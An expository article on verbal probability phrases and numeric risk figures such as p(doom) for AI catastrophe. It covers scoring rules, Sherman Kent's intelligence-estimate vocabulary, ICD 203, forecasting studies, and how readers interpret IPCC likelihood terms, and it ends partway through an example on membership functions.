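# Verbal probability phrases and what figures such as ten percent convey about AI risk

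## What a stated probability can mean

Verbal probability phrases, such as "unlikely", "a good chance" and "serious possibility", express in words how likely something is. People also express likelihood in figures, which have become common in public discussion of artificial intelligence. Researchers, company heads and journalists give a percentage, informally called p(doom), for the chance that AI will kill everyone or cause a disaster of similar size.

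Whether a figure is really more exact than a phrase depends on what the speaker means by it. A person who says "ten percent" may be reporting a degree of belief that they would defend against both five and twenty percent. They may instead mean something closer to "this could really happen, and you should take it seriously", which a phrase would have conveyed about as well.

### Credence, calibration and scoring rules

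A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to betting. With a credence of 0.8, a person can accept a price of 80 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains; with a credence of 0.1, the price drops to 10 dollars. The connection is loose, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet they think is favourable. A person's credences also have to be consistent with each other. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation will pay 75 dollars for a ticket on the statement and 30 dollars for a ticket on its negation. Exactly one of the tickets pays 100 dollars, so they lose 5 dollars whatever happens.

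A person's probabilities can be coherent even if the person is wrong about nearly everything. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Proper Scoring Rules* gives the example of a forecaster who is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days for which they announced a 90% chance of snow. Similarly, if a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, since a single 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In a town where it snows on one day in ten, a forecaster can be calibrated by announcing 10% every morning without looking at the sky.

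A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses this rule, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), while the site Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a smaller contest run by the mathematics department at York, in which entrants submit probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for every match of a football tournament. Over dozens of matches, differences in skill may become distinguishable from luck.

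The scoring rule has to reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually hold. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if doing so gives forecasters their best expected score. The Brier score is proper. If a forecaster's credence is 0.10, stating 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 30% raises it to 0.13, and stating 1% raises it to about 0.098.

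This kind of scoring doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to record the 0.81 penalty for a 10% forecast. People can compute a score only if they survive, and then the penalty is the square of the forecast: 0.01 for someone who said 10%, 0.0001 for someone who said 1%, and nothing for someone who said zero. The rule is therefore no longer proper, because everyone does best by saying zero, whatever they believe. Survival past a deadline doesn't discredit a 10% forecast either, since that forecast gave survival a 90% chance. Nor can anyone check calibration, because there is no series of similar cases. Forecasters can still build a record on disasters that leave survivors, or on intermediate steps towards extinction, though critics say that overestimates of rare events can go undetected there too. No score can establish how far such a record applies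 to forecasts of extinction, so that remains open to argument.

### What p(doom) leaves open

The expression seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It reached newspapers in 2023, but its users still have not agreed on which event it refers to.

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out the AI safety researcher's estimates. Christiano put 22% on AI taking over, 20% on most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Any of these could fairly answer "what is your p(doom)?", though the largest is more than double the smallest. The events also overlap, since 11 points of the 20% come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. In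 *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) list Christiano at 46%, alongside 20% for Yoshua Bengio and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, both prominent AI researchers. They warn that the people listed differ in what they count as doom and often give no timeframe, and that there is no standard method for arriving at a figure, so it is hard to see what the list compares.

The same p(doom) can refer to very different outcomes. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people who give the same number, one of whom expects machines to take human bodies apart for their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everybody may live well. People with similar expectations can also give different numbers. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines a conversation between Alice, who gives 90%, and Bob, who gives 5%. Both think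 humanity will very likely lose control of its future, and neither is much worried about extinction. Alice counts loss of control as doom and Bob does not, so they mistakenly conclude that they disagree about the facts.

The meaning of a stated probability also depends on the period it covers. King lists death within five to ten years and death within 80 to 200 years as separate things that people mean, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means death at any point in the future. Someone who thinks that present systems will stall but that their eventual successors will be hard to control may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out.

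Finally, some people state the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while others state the overall chance. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* asks speakers at least to separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk with everything considered. These figures can differ widely. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds it that way, and a 50% chance of doom if they do, puts the chance of doom from that route at 10%, and could state either 50% or 10% for the same opinion. The overall figure also depends on what people do about the danger, so a speaker who expects governments to step in may state a low number while regarding the technology as extremely dangerous.

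A probability can be stated clearly enough that a reader who disagrees with it knows what the disagreement is about. For example, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* gives 2.6% for misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of people) killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

### Five readings of "ten percent"

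Even if speaker and listener agree on the event, the date and the condition, it is unclear what kind of claim someone makes by saying "there is a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe."

In the strictest sense, a stated probability is calibrated. The speaker has a method or track record that supports the claim that events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time, and the difference between 10% and 15% is meaningful. Weather forecasters can show this for their rain forecasts, but nobody can show it for AI catastrophe, for the reasons above.

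On a less demanding reading, 10% is a rough credence. The speaker holds a degree of belief, and 10% is the nearest convenient label, accurate to perhaps an order of magnitude. Two commenters on King's post disagreed about how informative that is. One divided and multiplied 10% by ten, got a range from about nothing to 100%, and concluded that such numbers are empty. The other replied that the factor of ten should be applied to the odds. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9, so ten times higher is 10 to 9, or 53%, and ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1%. On that arithmetic the statement is vague but not empty, since it excludes both one in ten thousand and near certainty. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends that most people show the vagueness by giving a range.

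The same words can also mean only that the probability is high enough to require action, without specifying how far above that threshold it is. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* states that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify trying to get AI paused, and that differences above that level generally do not affect what to do. Someone who holds this view can say "ten percent" or "thirty percent" and mean the same thing.

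Some speakers who say ten percent are admitting ignorance. They have no model and no comparable cases, but interviewers usually want a single number. Zero would be absurd and fifty would sound hysterical, so they say ten. They might not mind if a listener wrote down 0.01% instead, whereas someone with a rough credence would object. Philosophers sometimes represent this state of mind by an interval instead of a single probability.

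Finally, the number may signal a person's group or attitude. King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word by which members of a group recognise one another, and complains that people announce high values to show that they belong. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends a similar use by the listener. Its writer would ask an employee of a leading AI company for a figure. An answer below 1% would suggest that the employee has not met the arguments, while an answer of 80% would mean that the conversation can move on to what the employee should do. The writer is not mainly interested in calibration, and gives a personal figure of about 80% while admitting to being badly uncalibrated on such things. But a number can sort people this way only if it roughly tracks their beliefs, so the defence supports the rough-credence reading about as much as the signal reading.

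### When a usage is conventional

If "ten percent" works like a phrase, its use is partly conventional. The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains it, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it persists because nobody has reason to depart from it while others conform. The usual example is driving on the right, since driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, but no driver has reason to switch alone. People can follow a convention without ever having agreed to it.

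Speakers who want to convey "far from certain, much too likely to ignore" need a phrase that listeners will understand that way. If enough people have used "ten percent" for this purpose, the next speaker has a reason to use it too. "Five percent" or "one in six" might have served instead if the habit had formed around them. People use other numbers this way in everyday speech, as when a parent says "I've told you a thousand times" to mean "many times."

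Lewis's account also requires that the people involved know about the shared practice and know that the others know about it, a condition that another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The case for a convention is weakest on this condition. People who discuss AI risk every week may share the habit of using the number to signal that a danger deserves attention, whatever the number's exact value. A newspaper reader who does not share the convention takes the figure for a measurement, with a precision that nobody meant to offer. Conventionality also comes in degrees, as Lewis allowed, so the useful question is how much of the choice of "ten" the habit explains.

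A single statement can serve several of these purposes at once. A researcher might really have a credence near 0.1, think that anything above 0.05 calls for regulation, and know that colleagues regard single-digit answers as naive. By saying "ten percent", the researcher reports that belief, claims that the risk is high enough to call for regulation, and stays in good standing with colleagues. To learn how much the belief contributes to the answer, we would need to know whether the researcher would have said "four percent" in front of the same colleagues if the credence had been 0.04.

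### Observations that would separate the readings

Bunching at round numbers is the easiest pattern to check for. If answers cluster at 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent and almost nobody says 7 or 13, they are not finely measured quantities. This counts against the calibrated reading but does little to distinguish between the other four, because people who answer honestly also round.

Varying how a question is asked is a better test of whether respondents hold a settled credence. A researcher can offer a percentage scale or odds that run down to one in a million, include or omit examples, and ask the question before or after others. Psychologists call these choices the elicitation. If respondents hold a settled credence, their answers should change only modestly between versions. If the typical answer changes by a factor of a thousand, they probably formed the number while answering. Researchers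 can also compare answers to related questions. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, and a speaker who answers "ten percent" to both either puts the whole risk before 2030 or is using a stock reply.

If people state a different probability from the one they privately believe, that would suggest the stated figure is a threshold claim or a signal. Such gaps are hard to detect, though people sometimes admit to them. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* tells forum readers that their personal figure runs from almost zero to almost 100%, but that they tell the average person "more than 1%". Comparing people's anonymous answers with what the same people say in public would show how common these gaps are.

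Credences should also change with evidence, and stronger evidence should change them more. Suppose someone at 10% learns something that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their odds should go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is about 18%. A figure that stays at 10% through years of large changes in AI is suspicious, although good and bad news can cancel out. A change alone also proves little, because a figure given as a signal changes whenever the group's fashion does, so it matters more whether the speaker can say what changed the number.

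It is hardest to observe whether the speaker would act differently at 1%, 10% and 30%. If the figure is a credence that guides decisions, the speaker's effort or willingness to pay should rise with it somewhere along that range. If it is a threshold claim, the speaker's behavior should jump at one point and not change above it. If it only signals membership in a group, a different value would change which group the speaker is associated with and little else. But identical conduct at 10% and 30% does not show that the speaker meant the figure loosely. A family that leaves home over a 10% chance of a flood would also leave over a 30% chance, and may have an excellent forecast.

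## "Serious possibility": the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia and the attempt to fix the words

In early 1951 officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union would arrange an invasion of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia was communist but had broken with Moscow in 1948, and the armies of its pro-Soviet neighbours were growing. In March the US intelligence agencies assessed the threat in a National Intelligence Estimate, a report that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted and the other agencies helped to revise and approve.

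The estimate, NIE 29-51, was titled "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951", but its conclusion contained no figure. A briefing paper from later that spring, CIA's *Yugoslavia*, reproduces the concluding paragraph. The agencies could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. Soviet leaders might expect the neighbouring states to win without drawing in the West. They might instead expect large-scale Western support for Yugoslavia, which would make an attack damaging to the attackers and a general war more likely. Or they might be ready for a general war and attack regardless. The agencies nevertheless judged from the military and propaganda preparations that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility."

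Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that had overseen the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for other intelligence officers, he recalls that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had meant by "serious possibility". The chairman and his staff were probably the estimate's most important readers. Kent answered that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

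Kent then asked the other Board members what odds of an attack they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The members had worked over the sentence and approved it without noticing that some of them thought an attack improbable while others thought it very likely. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones the members had really agreed on.

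No attack came in 1951. Under the Brier score, the lowest Board member would have received a penalty of 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the highest member 0.64. Nobody can score the published sentence, because it is compatible with all three forecasts. (One outcome would not show who had judged best in any case.)

The wording also made it hard to tell whether the agencies had changed their minds. They reviewed the estimate in early May, after Kent's conversation with the chairman. By then the neighbouring states had received more Soviet equipment and jet aircraft, and Bulgaria had moved units towards the border. CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) states that these developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion, then repeats the sentence about a serious possibility. A reader could not know whether the agencies had raised the odds from 65% to 75%, or had kept them the same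 and wanted people to pay more attention.

### Five steps instead of eleven

Kent thought odds could usefully be stated either in exact numbers, as actuaries and bookmakers do, or more roughly in words. The Board had avoided numbers and misused words, so he and Foster tried to fix the verbal terms with a chart of what each one meant.

They began with eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven different degrees of probability, and attached odds to each. Kent says this failed because intelligence data were too inexact to justify such sharp distinctions, and because even in the rare case where an analyst had exact odds, a phrase could not convey them to the reader. The two men started again from the numbers and settled on five steps between certainty and impossibility.

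| Kent's phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | |
| Almost certain | 93% | give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | give or take about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | give or take about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | give or take about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | give or take about 5 points |
| Impossibility | 0% | |

Kent's scale has small gaps. An analyst who puts a chance at 15% has no phrase for it, since "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" begins at 20%. Kent was more concerned that readers notice the chance each phrase leaves for the opposite outcome. He explained that an estimate calling it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane still meant about a 25% chance that he would.

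Colleagues pasted copies of the chart on their office walls, CIA speakers showed it as a slide at war colleges, and a retired officer printed a version in a book. Some people wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never bothered to learn what it was about. "We believe" and "we estimate" also came to mean "probable". Kent recalled that "we believe" came from a handwritten revision by General Smith, then head of the CIA, and that no drafter would tell him it broke the rules. Interpreters of aerial photographs had their own definitions, in which "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable" and "probable" meant roughly "almost certain". After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates.

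### The objections of the "poets"

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" to be mildly disapproving. By his account, the poets thought that someone writing about uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense. One of them told Kent that he was no mathematician but was more like the sociologists who invent artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision", and that he was ignoring the proper work of rhetoric.

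Much of the quarrel was over small words, such as "well" in the claim that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in mind, or "distinctly" in the claim that it is "distinctly possible" that somebody had just briefed him. Kent asked what such sentences would lose without these words. The poets answered that they would lose a flavour. Kent agreed, but said the flavour was one of odds, which the writer was suggesting but was unwilling to state. The poets replied that nobody had the evidence to write "probably" in such a sentence, so a definite term would only make the writer look silly. When Kent accused them of fudging, they invited him to write something without fudging.

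People who object to percentages for AI catastrophe make much the same complaint, that giving a figure overstates what the evidence supports. Kent's best answer to that complaint was the Yugoslav estimate. It left out the odds, so the State Department's planners and the members of the Board supplied their own. Kent also thought that analysts faced with a difficult judgment look for an expression that sounds definite but cannot be held against them later, and "serious possibility" was one of his examples. That charge is harder to establish from the Yugoslav case, because Kent himself had voted for the phrase with fairly definite odds in mind and was astonished to learn that his colleagues had different ones.

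Kent conceded that there are probably as many "poets" among readers as among writers, and that a careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain" is wasted on someone who reads for the general idea. He wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," but he had no remedy.

### "Possible" without an adjective

The chart covers only events whose likelihood an analyst can estimate. Kent had a separate rule for other events, and he considered it the first rule of the scheme. He illustrated it with a race between ten horses. Any of them could conceivably win, even one with three legs, but anybody who can see the horses can quote long odds against that one. Intelligence analysts often lack such information, because governments hide their plans and practise deception, and sometimes nobody has made the decision yet. Analysts can then say little more than that an event is neither certain nor impossible.

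Kent proposed that in that situation the analyst should write only that the event is "possible". Analysts would reserve the word for highly important matters whose chances nobody could estimate more closely, so readers would know to make contingency plans. He forbade "just possible", "a distinct possibility" and "a serious possibility", because the modifiers suggest odds and the bare word was supposed to avoid that. Kent also saw that readers who had met a long series of trivial "possibles" would not start planning at the next one.

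This is an early and explicit proposal for what can be called a marker of seriousness, an expression used to say that a danger deserves attention, whatever its exact probability. A speaker who says "ten percent" about AI catastrophe only because an interviewer wants a number could instead say "it is possible, and you should plan for it", which nobody would mistake for a measurement.

But the rule worked only if readers knew it, and Kent admitted that "possible" already had another use. People who rank things as certain, probable or possible use "possible" for a fairly low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. An unmodified "possible" sounds reassuring to them, which may be why writers add an adjective such as "serious".

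Officials also pressed analysts to give odds they did not have. Kent complains that if analysts wrote "it is impossible to estimate", officials would ask what they were paid for, or would flatter them as the experts and threaten to go to somebody who knew less. His office once had to draw up tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that someone would separate the tables from the accompanying warnings, so they printed across the tables, in red, that nobody should use them without the cautionary text.

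A footnote in the essay describes a problem with the chart. If an analyst sees a 30% chance of something important, that chance is highly significant, but the chart's phrase for it is "probably not", or its synonym "improbable". Kent thought that this would convey "a much more negative attitude" than the analyst intended. Psychologists now use the term directionality for whether an expression points towards the event happening or away from it. Kent said only that there were ways around the problem and that they took more words. The Board members who gave low odds on Yugoslavia faced the same problem. Someone who saw a 20% or 30% chance of an invasion, and wanted the government to prepare for it, could hardly call an invasion improbable, whereas "serious possibility" at least pointed the reader towards it happening.

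The phrase "a fair chance" caused a similar misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but used the phrase in their written report to President Kennedy. The general who wrote the report expected it to be read as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

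### What analysts and policy officers understood

Kent's evidence was one conversation and a round of questions to colleagues. David Wark put the question to a larger group at about the time Kent was writing. His paper *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports answers from 240 intelligence analysts at the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

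The first part of the questionnaire listed 41 expressions without any context. For each one, respondents marked a chance from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or "not applicable" if they thought no number fit. For the second part, Wark took 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, disguised the people and countries, and asked what probability each sentence expressed. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. If 20% or more marked "not applicable", he treated the expression as undefined.

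"Probably" easily met the standard for an agreed meaning. The most common answer was 75 among analysts and 70 among policy officers, and 90% of analysts and 86% of policy officers answered within ten points of their group's figure. Agreement was even stronger on "almost certainly". "Unlikely" also met the standard, with a most common answer of 20. In all, 16 of the 41 expressions did.

Respondents did not agree on what "serious possibility" meant. Analysts most often answered 60% and policy officers 70%, but only 49% of the analysts and 55% of the officers came within ten points of those figures. The analysts' answers also had two separate peaks, so 60% was not a clear favourite. Wark's graph shows a substantial spread of answers, from 25% to 95%. Policy officers generally gave lower figures than analysts for the same words, as the State Department's planners had in 1951, but their most common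 answer for this phrase was higher. With 63 officers and such scattered answers, that difference may not mean much. The lack of agreement is the more reliable finding, and it shows that the Board's members were not alone in their confusion.

The results for "possibly" are harder to interpret. The most common answer in both groups was 50, and only about half of the respondents answered within ten points of it. When an answer covered several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded their average. Someone who agreed with Kent that "possible" covers everything from 10 to 90 was therefore recorded as 50, as was someone who thought it meant even odds. As a result, we cannot tell from the survey how many people already used the word in Kent's way.

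Wark did not control the conditions in which people filled in the form, and he conceded that supervisors' attitudes or office discussion could have influenced the answers. Only one of the 303 people who returned the form rejected numbers for every expression, but others who disliked putting numbers on words may have thrown it away. For most of the expressions he could compare, the most common answer changed little when the words appeared in a sentence, although one sentence gives much less context than a full report.

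### The scale that US agencies use now

US intelligence agencies eventually adopted an official list of terms. The current version is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, signed in January 2015 by the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees the agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is called, analysts who state a likelihood must choose from these terms:

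| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

Later amendments dealt with training and with the official who handles complaints about analysis, but did not change the scale. The directive still appears in a July 2026 copy of ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. British officials have a comparable scale.

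The directive also separates likelihood, the chance of the event, from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts can use a low confidence level to show that they know little, which is how Kent had wanted to use "possible", but the likelihood scale has no term for an important event whose odds nobody can estimate.

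Readers may not follow official definitions. Most respondents in Wark's survey placed "unlikely" between 10 and 30 percent, but the official range is 20 to 45 percent. An analyst can therefore correctly call a 40 percent chance "unlikely", and a reader who goes by ordinary usage will take it to mean something closer to 20 percent. The official term for a 10 percent chance is "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". Someone who says "ten percent" to warn people about AI would probably not accept either phrase as a translation, even though both include that probability.

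Analysts do not always use the terms either. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a chart of likelihood terms, but its key judgments used none of them and gave only confidence levels. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the directive's framework. The analyst recommends four categories instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Kent had given a similar reason for abandoning his eleven steps.

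### How much accuracy the words lose

Researchers can test whether people can make such fine distinctions if they have enough forecasts with known outcomes. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that the Good Judgment Project collected between 2011 and 2015. The project recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,832 participants gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

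The researchers calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and measured how much worse the scores became. Under Directive 203, for example, a forecast of 60% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely". If the rounded forecasts scored just as well, the extra detail in the percentages was noise.

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts to the directive's seven categories made the average score 0.7% worse, a very small but statistically reliable loss. For superforecasters, the top two percent of participants in each year, the loss was 6.1%. Rounding to three equal categories, roughly what "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence provide, made the average score 11.8% worse, and rounding to two made it 31.4% worse. For superforecasters, those losses were 236% and 562%.

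Those last figures look enormous partly because superforecasters' original penalties were so small. A forecast of 2% for an event that does not happen gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 3%, the middle of the directive's lowest category, raises the penalty to only 0.0009. With two categories, the forecast is rounded to 25% and the penalty rises to 0.0625, more than 150 times the original.

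The test also leaves out misunderstanding, the problem that started Kent on his project. It assumes that everyone reads "likely" as exactly 67.5%. Wark's survey shows that real readers don't, so the 0.7% measures only the loss from having few categories. An official scale that people shared would lose little, but the Board's phrase in 1951, "serious possibility," covered everything from 20 to 80 percent.

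Kent's judgment that eleven steps were too many holds for most forecasters but perhaps not for the best. Friedman and colleagues calculated how many equal categories a person's forecasts could be sorted into before adding more stopped improving the score. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. The study's regression gives an estimate of between three and four for a typical man outside that group, though small gains are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. Participants also often rounded on their own. Of all forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five, so a round number does not show that a forecast is uninformative.

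For AI risk the low end of the scale matters most, and there the results are mixed. In a separate test, the researchers rounded all forecasts below about 14%, a range that includes both "one percent" and "ten percent", to a single value. Superforecasters lost a great deal of accuracy. Across all participants, the average Brier score became 3.4% worse but the median improved slightly, and under a logarithmic score both improved. Many people's distinctions between small probabilities therefore added little or made their forecasts worse. The forecast events were also 76 days away on average, and the researchers warn that they cannot tell from their data how much precision is justified over several years, let alone over the decades that many statements about AI catastrophe cover.

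Giving a number does not correct a bad judgment either. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. They answered surveys without the research and review that go into a real estimate, so this measures their intuition. Their biases were similar whether they answered in words or in numbers, and two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

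## "Very likely": how readers understand the defined terms of climate reports

Kent never got his colleagues to keep to one vocabulary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has gone further by tying a short list of phrases to ranges of probability, instructing its authors to follow the list, and printing the definitions in its reports. If publishing definitions solves Kent's problem, readers should understand "very likely" roughly as the authors meant it.

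### The panel's scale

The current definitions are in a footnote to the panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, list ten terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not | above 50% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
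| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Climate reports put these terms in italics so that readers can tell a defined "likely" from an ordinary one. One report, for example, calls human influence *very likely* the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s, and calls it *virtually certain* that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s.

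The ranges overlap, unlike those in the US intelligence directive. Formally, "likely" means only a chance of at least 66%, so a 97% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely" and "extremely likely". But a reader may reasonably assume that authors who were 97% sure would have chosen a stronger term, and so take "likely" to exclude the top of its official range.

The panel also has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Its authors sometimes use both scales in one sentence, a practice the US directive forbids. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the panel had not updated this framework since 2010, although critics had complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that its scales were not clearly distinguished.

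### What readers took the terms to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each participant read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, with the probability term highlighted. One sentence was that a large and abrupt change in the ocean's overturning circulation this century is very unlikely. Participants moved a cursor along a scale to show the probability they thought the report's authors meant, and then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

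The researchers gave four groups different amounts of help. The first group saw no definitions. The second saw the panel's table and could reopen it at any time. The third saw the panel's range printed beside the term in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range in the same place, five or ten percentage points wide.

The table below gives the median answers. The "words only" column combines the first two groups, and the last column combines the other two.

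| Term | Panel's range | Words only in the sentence | Range printed in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who misunderstood a term nearly always erred towards 50%. They misunderstood "very unlikely" the most. The typical reader took it to mean 33%, which is more than three times the top of its defined range and no lower than the typical reading of "unlikely". A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. Most people also put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

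Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the panel's range when the sentence contained only words. Printing the range beside the word reduced this to 41%. The table on its own did much less. On a stricter test, which required both the lowest and the highest value to lie inside the panel's range, 6% of answers passed in the group without definitions and 13.5% in the group that could consult the table. (These two figures leave out "more likely than not", which was easier.)

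Some of the pull towards 50% has simple causes. Someone who misreads a term defined as 90–100% can hardly err upwards. Budescu and colleagues had also rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, which produced some double negatives, such as "it is unlikely that future tropical cyclones will not become more intense". A reader who lost track of the negatives would have given a high answer. Double negatives cannot explain much of the result for "very unlikely", because two of its three sentences had none, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

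Another possibility is that people reported their own opinions about the climate instead of what they thought the authors meant. The researchers had measured participants' attitudes to climate change beforehand and found no consistent connection between those attitudes and how they read the terms.

A vaguely described event may also affect how readers interpret the probability phrase. Participants gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which doesn't define "extreme", than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The two sentences differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to define the event before arguing about its probability, which people who give a p(doom) often fail to do.

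*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports, either with the translation table available or with the range printed in the sentence itself. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel had intended. Printing the range brought their answers closer to the definitions, helped them tell the terms apart, and made readings in different languages more alike. The results from Illinois therefore also held in other languages and countries.

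### How to measure the meaning of a phrase

The simplest way to measure what a phrase means is to ask people for the single number that best matches it, as Wark did with intelligence analysts in the 1960s. This is quick and makes answers easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether someone who answers "70%" for "likely" would also accept 60% or 85%. Asking for the lowest and highest acceptable values does show this. But a range treats every number inside it as equally good and a number just outside it as wrong, which is not how people use words.

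Psychologists therefore also use membership functions, which assign each probability a value from 0 (the phrase does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). In a 1986 article, *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed how to measure these functions. They displayed probabilities as areas on spinners like those in board games. Participants judged which of two spinners a phrase described better, and by how much. The researchers used many such comparisons to calculate a separate function for each person and phrase.

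Suppose that two readers, Ana and Ben, have these functions for "likely", with values of zero everywhere else:

| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

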